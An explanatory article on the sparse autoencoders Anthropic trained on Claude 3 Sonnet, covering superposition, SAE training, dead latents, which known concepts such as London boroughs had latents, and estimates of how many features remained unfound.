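# Missing features and the cost of finding them all in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet sparse autoencoders

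## The three sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Anthropic trained three SAEs of different sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time, and published the results in May 2024 in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Each unit of an SAE is called a latent, and all the latents in one SAE make up its dictionary. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, and the concepts they matched ranged from the Golden Gate Bridge to scam emails.

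The paper also reports that even the largest dictionary had no dedicated latent for some concepts Sonnet knew. For example, Sonnet could list every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had their own latent. Templeton and colleagues judged that finding every feature with the same methods would take much more compute than training the model itself. In its public summary, Anthropic described the features it had found as "a small subset of all the concepts learned by the model". The company posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, and Templeton and colleagues still call their suite of features incomplete in the abstract. The posted version repeats the 2024 statistics, so it provides no evidence about any dictionaries Anthropic has trained since.

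### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer contains a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each number inside that block is a neuron. The obvious way to study a model is to look at what makes each neuron active, and this works for some neurons. For instance, some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to curves and little else.

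Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who sees a high value on such a neuron learns little about which of these is present.

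The usual explanation combines two hypotheses, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept, then called a feature, as a direction in its activation space. If feature 1 has direction $W_1$ and is present with strength $x_1$, and feature 2 has direction $W_2$ and strength $x_2$, the activations are the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, plus a similar term for each other feature present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". On this view, a neuron with one clear meaning is a special case in which a feature's direction happens to lie along a single coordinate.

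The superposition hypothesis is that a model has more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can fit only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number it can fit that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these directions causes interference, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of many others. The interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because few are then active together.

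Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does carry over, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, and a model's width does not limit the number of its features in practice.

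Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues gave an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron turns on for A alone, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average prediction loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model guesses between two tokens in every case, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train models whose neurons each respond to one feature, the group chose to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

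Neurons look better in more recent work than this account suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the open model Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. They reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly with about 200 MLP neurons, holding the rest at their average values. This explanation was as compact as the one they obtained from SAE latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate what an MLP block computes. The neurons were about as interpretable as the latents at their strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable over the full range.

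In one test, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases, picked the latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase, and checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for latents and in almost none for neurons. A dictionary can therefore add the most for narrow, individually rare concepts, and most of the concepts missing from the Sonnet dictionaries are of this kind.

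Templeton and colleagues correlated a random sample of latents from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Inspecting neurons one at a time would therefore have missed most of what that dictionary found.

### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

If activations are sums of feature directions, the task is to work backwards from the sums to the directions and their strengths, which mathematicians call dictionary learning. This involves finding millions of strengths from a much shorter list of activations, which is possible only because nearly all the strengths are zero at any one token. An exact solution is still computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE as an approximation that takes little compute and could handle very large datasets. They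 also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the model itself cannot use.

The SAEs for Sonnet have two layers. The first, the encoder, computes how active each latent is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of the model's $D$ activations at one token, which the researchers rescale so that its squared length averages $D$. $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for latent $i$, and its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$ is large when the two point the same way. The learned constant $b^{enc}_i$ sets how strong the match has to be for the latent to turn on. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or on with a positive strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$.

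The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the active latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{a} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $F$ is the number of latents in the dictionary, and $\mathbf{a}$ is a learned constant vector. Each $f_i$ is the strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ that the encoder computes. The direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which latent $i$ adds when it is active, is the SAE's estimate of a feature direction in the model. Templeton and colleagues also call the latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the model represents and what the SAE has found.

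Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise a loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of}\left[\,|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\left(f_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\right)\right]$$

The average is over the training data, and the vertical bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active latent and so pushes most latents to zero. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and was 5 for Sonnet.

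The factor $|\mathbf{d}_i|$ is the length of the latent's decoder direction, and it prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty just by rescaling the latent. Without the factor, a latent with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 could be rescaled to strength 0.02 and length 100, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and reduce the penalty a hundredfold. With the factor, the latent contributes 2 to the penalty either way. The 2023 SAEs had avoided the problem by fixing every direction at length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal report from April of that year, describes the switch to the new penalty as probably the most important change in the training procedure.

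This loss does not require a latent for each concept. Both terms are averages over the training text, so a concept that rarely appears there has little effect on the loss, whether or not a latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues wanted interpretable latents and used the loss as a proxy for that. They wrote that they had no established measure of a dictionary's quality.

### Size, activity and dead latents

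Templeton and colleagues trained all three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They chose it partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also combines the output of all the earlier layers, which helps when a model has spread a feature over several of them. They picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The SAEs therefore cover only one point in the model's computation and miss features that form only in later layers.

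Anthropic trained the autoencoders on text similar to parts of Sonnet's pretraining data. The training data contained no images and no conversations in Sonnet's assistant format. Some latents still generalized beyond this data. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, also activated on pictures of the bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the latent matched something the model uses.

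| Dictionary | Latents | Dead share (approx.) | Alive latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. For the largest, that is less than one latent in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% as reconstruction error. Most of the variance comes from whatever is frequent and strong in the activations, so a dictionary could lack thousands of rare concepts and still explain nearly as much variance. The 65% therefore does not measure coverage, the share of concepts known to the model that have their own latent.

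The share of dead latents matters more for coverage. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, and the alive counts in the table are calculated from their rounded percentages. The 34M dictionary has eight times as many latents as the 4M one, but only about 4.3 times as many alive ones. Compared with the 1M dictionary, it has 32 times as many latents and roughly 11 times as many alive ones.

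The counts of dead and alive latents are only a rough guide to how many concepts a dictionary covers. A working latent for a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually not activate anywhere in the sample, so it would count as dead. Alive latents also don't all represent new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" latent in the 1M dictionary had become two in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary, a pattern known as feature splitting. Other latents in the larger dictionaries, including a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest one, so some of the added latents did represent new concepts.

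The high death rate seems to have come with the move to Sonnet. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead under its new training recipe, and that dictionaries of up to "single digit millions" had trained without trouble. It had therefore stopped resampling, which restarted dead latents on data that the SAE reconstructed badly. It also noted that the error at the start of training grew with dictionary size, which might cause problems in large enough dictionaries. A month later, 35% of the latents in the 4M dictionary for Sonnet were dead.

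Later research treats dead latents as a training problem that better methods can reduce, as Templeton and colleagues expected. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 72% dead latents on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. The paper attributes the difference to activations whose average is far from zero. A latent whose encoder weights point away from that average gets a negative input from the start, so it never becomes active and receives no training signal. This explains differences between models better than it explains the results on Sonnet, where three SAEs trained on the same layer had very different death rates.

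*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to the training procedure that cut dead latents from about 20% to near zero on two small open models. Its dictionaries had 4,096 and about 65,000 latents, so the result is weak evidence about dictionaries with 34 million. Eliminating all dead latents at that size would raise the number of alive latents from 11.7 million to 33.6 million, slightly less than a threefold gain. But Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of the full set of features.

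## London boroughs and chemical elements: which known concepts had a latent

Nobody has a list of everything Sonnet represents, so nobody can directly check whether a dictionary is complete. Templeton and colleagues instead used existing lists, such as the boroughs of London and the chemical elements, and searched their dictionaries for a latent matching each item. Many items had no matching latent. The less often a concept appeared in text, the larger a dictionary had to be to contain a latent for it.

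### The completeness test

The researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and kept the five latents most active on the final token. An automated pipeline then had Sonnet read passages that activate each latent and explain what they have in common. A human rater counted the concept as covered if any of the five explanations specifically named it, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

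Templeton and colleagues illustrated the rater's threshold with two similar explanations. A latent explained as "mentions of mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count as a latent for Feynman, while one explained as "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not. They described most cases as much clearer. Without such a threshold, the test would be too easy to pass, because a single latent for physicists would count for every physicist.

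The test is still lenient in some ways. A latent for one aspect of a borough can count as a latent for the whole borough, and a latent needs to be active on only one prompt. A latent's sensitivity is how often it activates when its supposed concept is present in the text, and Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure at scale. They did a basic check on the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which was the most active latent, on average, over the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Most latents had no such check. A latent that passes the test on "The physicist Richard Feynman" could miss many other mentions of him.

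The limit of five latents works in the opposite direction, since it can make a concept count as missing even when it has a latent. Up to about 300 latents are active on an average token, and many of them relate to the word or the general category. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent in the 34M dictionary was the one for the bridge itself. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. If these four and one other latent had been stronger than the dedicated one, it would have ranked sixth and been missed.

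Latents far down the ranking can still affect the model's answer. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects on the answer, but it was only the 70th most active. This is a harder case than the completeness test, because the prompt doesn't mention the Lakers, while each prompt in the test ends with the concept itself. The limit of five probably makes the coverage figures somewhat too low, though the published results don't show by how much.

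### The borough result

Coverage rose with dictionary size but was far from complete even in the 34M dictionary, which had latents for about 60% of London's boroughs, or about 19 of 32. Sonnet could name the boroughs and tens of individual streets in many of them.

Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that Sonnet contains many more features than they had found, and that larger SAEs might be able to extract them. This goes further than the observation, because Sonnet could answer correctly about the boroughs without having a separate direction for each one in its middle-layer activations, the only place these SAEs could find it.

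A study of other models gives some reason to doubt that knowledge always comes with such a direction. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined 25 types of fact, such as which capital belongs to which country. For each type, they fitted a single linear map from a model's activations for the subject ("France") to the activations from which it produces the answer ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activations and checked whether the model gave a different subject's answer. If it almost always does, the model represents that type of fact nearly linearly.

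The edit often failed for stars and their constellations. The open model OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained a few worked examples, but the edit succeeded only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times in the model's training data. The experiment tested links between two things, while an SAE is used to find directions for single things, so the result can't settle the case of the boroughs. But it shows that a model can know rare facts without representing them in the simplest linear form. Some of the 13 missing boroughs may therefore have no direction of their own for a larger dictionary to find.

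### What a larger dictionary adds

The three Sonnet dictionaries also show how the latents for related concepts change as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues found latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, with directions close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and some for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. In the same area, one "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

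The number of alive latents grew at nearly the same rate, from 1.0 million to 2.7 million to 11.7 million. If every latent in the 1M dictionary had split into eleven, as the San Francisco latent did, the resulting latents would make up about 11.3 million of the 11.7 million, leaving almost no room for new concepts. So if the larger dictionaries cover many more concepts, the San Francisco split can't be typical.

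The earthquake latents in the same area had no counterpart in the 1M dictionary, where even the closest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes. This is evidence that a dictionary can miss a subject that is neither obscure nor especially narrow, although it rests on a search of only the nearest latents.

Two examples can't show how common each outcome is. To measure this, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information and now adds it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they use the similarity between decoder directions to predict the result.

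When the method was applied to dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had little similarity to any latent in a dictionary half the size. One of these new latents responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, from 2.70 to 3.29, because it lacked a suitable latent, while the larger dictionary's error rose by 0.29. This result supports the interpretation that the earthquake latents capture new information, although the largest of these GPT-2 dictionaries had 98,304 latents, less than a hundredth of the number alive in the 34M dictionary.

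Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger dictionaries that seemed to combine several latents from a smaller one. They explain this with an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates one latent instead of two.

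The L1 penalty used for Sonnet favors latents for such combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are both present with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. Two separate latents then contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, before multiplication by $\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent gives the same reconstruction, a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, but contributes only about 1.41. A dictionary with spare latents can therefore lower the loss by using one for a common combination, even if the model has no separate feature for it.

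### How common a concept has to be

To find out why some concepts had a latent and others did not, Templeton and colleagues compared the completeness test results with how often each concept appeared in text, starting with the chemical elements. Elements almost always had a latent if they appeared often in a stand-in for the SAEs' training data, and had none if they appeared rarely or not at all.

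The researchers then extended the study to four categories of 100 to 200 concepts each: elements, cities, animals and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts with single-word names that have few other common meanings, and made sure the names ranged from common to very rare. In every category, the larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency a concept needed to have a latent was also about the same in each category.

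For each dictionary, the researchers identified the frequency at which a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent. This was consistently slightly lower than one divided by the number of alive latents. If $p_{50}$ is that frequency, as a share of tokens, and $N$ is the number of alive latents, then

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

The table gives $1/N$ for each dictionary. The last column is relevant to how the researchers counted alive latents. It assumes that mentions of a concept are scattered at random through the text, so the chance of finding none in 10 million tokens is $e^{-10{,}000{,}000/N}$.

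| Dictionary | Alive latents (*N*) | Frequency 1/*N* | Chance of no mention in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens | under 0.01% |
| 4M | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens | about 3% |
| 34M | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens | about 43% |

In the 34M dictionary, about half of the concepts that appear roughly once in 12 million tokens had a latent, and rarer concepts were less likely to have one.

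The chance that a concept has a latent follows approximately the same S-shaped curve in all three dictionaries when plotted against the concept's frequency multiplied by $N$, the number of alive latents. The chance is even when this product is slightly below 1. A concept that appears once in 3 million tokens would probably have no latent in the 1M dictionary (where the product is about 0.3), have about an even chance in the 4M dictionary (0.9), and probably have one in the 34M dictionary (3.9).

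Templeton and colleagues used the same relationship to estimate what rarer concepts would require. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one specifically for it, about 85 times as many as the 34M dictionary had. If 65% of latents were still dead, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total. Training data would also have to grow in proportion if an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it.

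The billion-latent estimate is a long extrapolation. The largest of the three dictionaries has 11 times as many alive latents as the smallest, and the estimate extends the trend by a further factor of 85. It also depends on the count of alive latents, which is unreliable for rare concepts because it comes from a sample of only 10 million tokens. As the table shows, a working latent for a concept at the 34M dictionary's even point would have roughly a 43% chance of being counted as dead if it responded to nothing else. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the chance would be 99%. Testing the estimate would need a much larger sample.

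The frequency counts have weaknesses too. The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, which produces false positives for a word like "lead", which usually doesn't mean the metal. To limit these, the four-category study used only unambiguous words. The search also misses names followed by a comma or full stop, mentions in other languages, and descriptions that don't use the name, though many Sonnet latents respond to all of these.

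If the search missed half of all mentions in every category, the true $p_{50}$ would be twice the measured one. The curves for the three dictionaries would still overlap, because all three would shift by the same amount. The overlap is therefore better evidence than the near match between $p_{50}$ and $1/N$. In the list of key results in the version of the paper posted in 2026, Templeton and colleagues claim only that there "appears to be a systematic relationship" between a concept's frequency and the dictionary size it needs.

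### Zipf's law and other explanations

The training loss gives a reason why frequency should matter. Suppose a dedicated latent lowers the loss by $g$ each time its concept appears, as the "blue square" latent does by reducing the penalty. If the concept appears on a share $p$ of tokens, the latent lowers the average loss by $p \times g$. When $g$ is similar for all concepts, a dictionary with $N$ latents lowers the average loss most by covering the $N$ most common concepts. The cutoff is the frequency of the $N$th most common concept.

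This alone doesn't explain why the cutoff should be close to $1/N$. In a footnote, Templeton and colleagues suggested a possible connection with Zipf's law. The law describes many collections, including the words of a language, in which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow it, the $N$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/N$, so a dictionary with ten times as many alive latents would reach concepts ten times as rare.

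The researchers labelled this as speculation, and the data are not enough to confirm it. They tested a few hundred hand-picked names, not a ranking of everything Sonnet represents. A slightly different law would look much the same. If frequency fell in proportion to $1/n^{1.1}$ instead of $1/n$, the 34M curve would be out of line with the 1M curve by a factor of only about 1.3, which is easy to overlook on a logarithmic scale.

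The frequency study did not test what the law would imply for latents in general. If the activity of all 11.7 million alive latents followed Zipf's law exactly, and the most common one was active on every token, an average token would have about 17 active latents, which is the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ up to 11.7 million terms. The researchers reported an average of fewer than 300, which is compatible with 17, but if the real figure is in the hundreds, the law can't describe the dictionary as a whole. Even if the law holds for names of things, it only describes how quickly concepts get rarer and sets no limit on how many there are.

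Training data could also explain the pattern. A concept may need to appear a certain number of times in training before an SAE forms a latent for it, however many latents are free. In the scaling analysis that Anthropic used to plan the 34M run, the optimal number of latents and the optimal number of training steps both increase with compute. If the larger dictionaries were also trained on more text, some of the rarer concepts may have gained latents because of the extra text rather than the extra size. Data does seem to affect which latents form. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that separate training runs share more of their latents with more data, although other measures of quality behave differently.

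The rare concepts may have been missing only from the dictionaries, or Sonnet itself may have represented them poorly. The SAEs' training text resembled Sonnet's own, so a concept that was rare for the SAEs was also rare for the model, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate these explanations. Training an SAE on text rich in one subject should reveal more of that subject's concepts if the SAE's data is the limit, but not if Sonnet itself is.

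All three SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model. The 34M dictionary had latents for concepts that were too rare for the 1M dictionary, so Sonnet must have represented those concepts in some form. The smaller SAE was clearly a limit for concepts that occur between about once in a million and once in 12 million tokens. For rarer concepts, the three dictionaries provide no such evidence.

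Merullo and colleagues found that types of fact had a nearly linear representation in OLMo-7B once the subject and the answer had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The model trained on roughly 2 trillion tokens, so that is about once in 2 billion tokens, or some 170 times rarer than the 34M dictionary's even point. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000 appearances, which suggests that larger models may need fewer. These are counts of word pairs rather than single names, and Anthropic has not published the size of Sonnet or its training data. But the gap is so large that Sonnet probably represents many concepts that are much rarer than the 34M dictionary could reach.

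Chance also affects which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of each pair of SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both close to its partner's. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, while SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

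The latents that were active least often were also the least likely to be shared, and some of those found in only one SAE had clear meanings. Near the threshold, it may be partly luck whether a concept gets a latent, which could be one reason the Sonnet results follow a gradual curve and not a sharp cutoff. A second 34M run might have had latents for some of the missing boroughs and lacked them for others. The effect may be smaller for Sonnet than these numbers suggest, because Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the type Anthropic used. But agreement fell as their dictionaries got larger, and their largest had far fewer latents than the 34M dictionary.

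### Concepts expressed by several latents

A concept with no latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of New York City. If a dictionary has latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", the two together are enough to identify the city, but a search for a New York City latent would find nothing. Similarly, the dictionary might reconstruct Sonnet's activations for a borough with no latent by combining latents for London, local government and the letters of the borough's name.

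Leask and colleagues tested how well combinations of this kind work. They trained a second, smaller SAE to rebuild the direction of each of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary from a set of 2,304 more general directions, using about four on average. It rebuilt the "Einstein" latent from directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A dictionary too small to have an Einstein latent could still represent him roughly by combining such directions.

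The description would be incomplete, because over the whole dictionary the combinations explained about 55% of the variance of the original directions. The researchers also gave a language model explanations of the general directions that made up a latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the other four options were random latents, so the task was to tell Einstein from something like rugby rather than from another German physicist. Telling the missing boroughs apart would be harder, because they share almost everything except their names and locations.

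The 60% figure therefore measures the share of boroughs that had a latent a person could look up, which is what matters to someone who wants to search a dictionary or watch for a particular concept. It doesn't measure how much of Sonnet's information about the boroughs survives in the reconstruction. A test of that would have to count sets of latents as well as single ones.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built such a test for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used pictures that people had labelled with attributes, such as a bird's striped belly, and looked for the latents that best predicted each label. Their method starts with the best single latent and adds others only while the match improves. Sets chosen this way consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. A striped belly, for example, might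 correspond to one latent for stripes and another for the belly.

Accepting sets of latents makes accidental matches more likely. Klotz and colleagues found that match scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs with random weights, because there were more latents to choose from. They corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, to test whether the matched latents switched on and off with it. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but do worse on the paired images. A set-based version of the borough test would need both controls, since some combination of the 11.7 million latents is likely to fit almost any borough by chance.

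## San Francisco coffee shops: estimates of how many features were not found

The missing boroughs show that the 34M dictionary was incomplete, but not by how much. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They wrote that they had no estimate of the total number of features and added "if that's even the right frame!", a remark quoted in Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). Several people have since tried to estimate the shortfall, either from what Claude knows or from how much a model of its size could hold.

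### Olah's argument and the "dark matter" comparison

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the paper, made a rough estimate two months later in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. He pointed out that the dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also discuss the city's small coffee shops and answer questions about its street intersections. He presumed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. This suggested at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the text.

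Olah put the number of features already found at 13 million, slightly more than the 11.7 million alive latents. A hundred times either number is more than a billion.

The frequency threshold gives a similar total. If a neighbourhood is mentioned once in about 12 million tokens and a coffee shop a hundredth as often, a dictionary would need about 1.2 billion alive latents to have an even chance of including a feature for the shop.

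The estimate is weakest where it extrapolates from San Francisco to the whole model. A hundred places per neighbourhood would multiply the San Francisco latents by a hundred, but the whole dictionary would grow that much only if its average latent had a hundred missing concepts. A latent for a type of programming error may not subdivide as easily as place names do. Olah's second example, people, supports the extrapolation a little. Claude could identify him, but the dictionary was clearly a long way from having a "Chris Olah" latent, and a great many other people must be about as prominent in the training text.

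Olah also raised the possibility of "memorization features", which would help a model recite particular passages. Bricken and colleagues had found groups of features in a small model that work in sequence, where each feature makes likely a token that activates the next feature. If a larger model stores memorized passages this way, one long passage could require many features that are active almost nowhere else. Such features would be very numerous, and each would activate extremely rarely.

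Olah compared these rare features to dark matter, which astronomers cannot observe directly but can detect by its influence. Similarly, Claude's answers about a coffee shop show that the model has information about the shop, even though no latent represents it. In his analogy, dictionary learning is a telescope. Early dictionaries showed only the brightest stars, which are the most common and important features, and better dictionaries show fainter ones. Olah thought that the features too faint to see might be the vast majority, although each would matter less because it is so rarely active.

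He thought that finding the rare features depends on someone developing a form of dictionary learning that is orders of magnitude more efficient, which "doesn't seem totally impossible, but also seems very uncertain". He suggested studying the rare features indirectly if no one does.

In another note in the same update, researchers at Anthropic tried to measure the sensitivity of four Sonnet latents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for each latent's concept in 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. The snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, contained too little text about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that latent's sensitivity. A neighbourhood coffee shop is a much rarer topic and would need a far larger sample.

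### Estimates from other starting points

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", but he gave no calculation. He thanked Olah for feedback on a draft, so the agreement between their figures is weak evidence that either is right. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Sonnet, which only makes sense if that number includes the dead latents. OpenAI's guess for the most advanced models was higher, at billions or trillions.

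Researchers who discussed the Sonnet paper online started instead from the size of the model. No figure had been published, so one of them guessed that Sonnet was about as large as the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama, whose residual stream has 8,192 dimensions. (A parameter is one of the numbers a model learns in training.) The discussion produced three different estimates for a model of this size.

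One estimate assumes that the number of things a model can store grows with the square of the width of its residual stream, as some theoretical work and experiments on memorization suggest. A second assumes that a dictionary needs about as many parameters as the model it describes. Each latent's direction takes 8,192 numbers, so this estimate is the model's parameter count divided by 8,192. A third starts from a guess that such a model stores 6 billion bits of memorized information and divides that by 12 bits per feature, enough to distinguish 4,096 possibilities.

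| Starting point | Calculation | Features | Multiple of the 11.7 million alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many dictionary parameters as model parameters | 70 billion ÷ 8,192 | 8.5 million | 0.7 |
| Width of the residual stream, squared | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67 million | 6 |
| Memorized information | 6 billion bits ÷ 12 | 500 million | 43 |
| Places per San Francisco neighbourhood | 13 million × 100 | 1.3 billion | 111 |

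The three estimates based on model size differ by a factor of about 60, although they all describe the same imagined model. The lowest is probably wrong, because the 34M dictionary already had more alive latents than that estimate and still lacked features for 40% of the boroughs. The estimate could be right only if many of the latents were fragments or combinations of the model's real features.

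The estimate from width depends heavily on the guess about Sonnet's width. With the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, the estimate rises from 67 million to 151 million. With 30,000 dimensions, which another participant considered a likely upper limit, it reaches 900 million. The estimate from memorized information is also uncertain because, as a participant pointed out at the time, models can exploit regularities in the world to know more while memorizing fewer bits. The person who proposed that estimate also doubted that SAEs would work for features this rare.

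Sonnet may therefore have 10 to 100 times as many features as the autoencoders found, though this is a reasonable guess and not a measurement. The high estimates also all depend on the assumption that each item of knowledge has its own feature, and none of them includes a test of it.

### Knowing about a coffee shop without a feature for it

An estimate of a billion features assumes that each coffee shop has its own direction in the model's activations. As with the boroughs, the model could answer questions about the shops correctly without having a separate direction for each one.

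A model could represent street intersections, one of Olah's own examples, without having a feature for each one. A city with 1,000 streets has 499,500 possible pairs of streets, and some thousands of those pairs might meet. A model with 1,000 features, one for each street, could represent any intersection by activating two of them, and later layers could then work out what is there. It could represent a coffee shop in a similar way, by combining features for coffee shops, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name.

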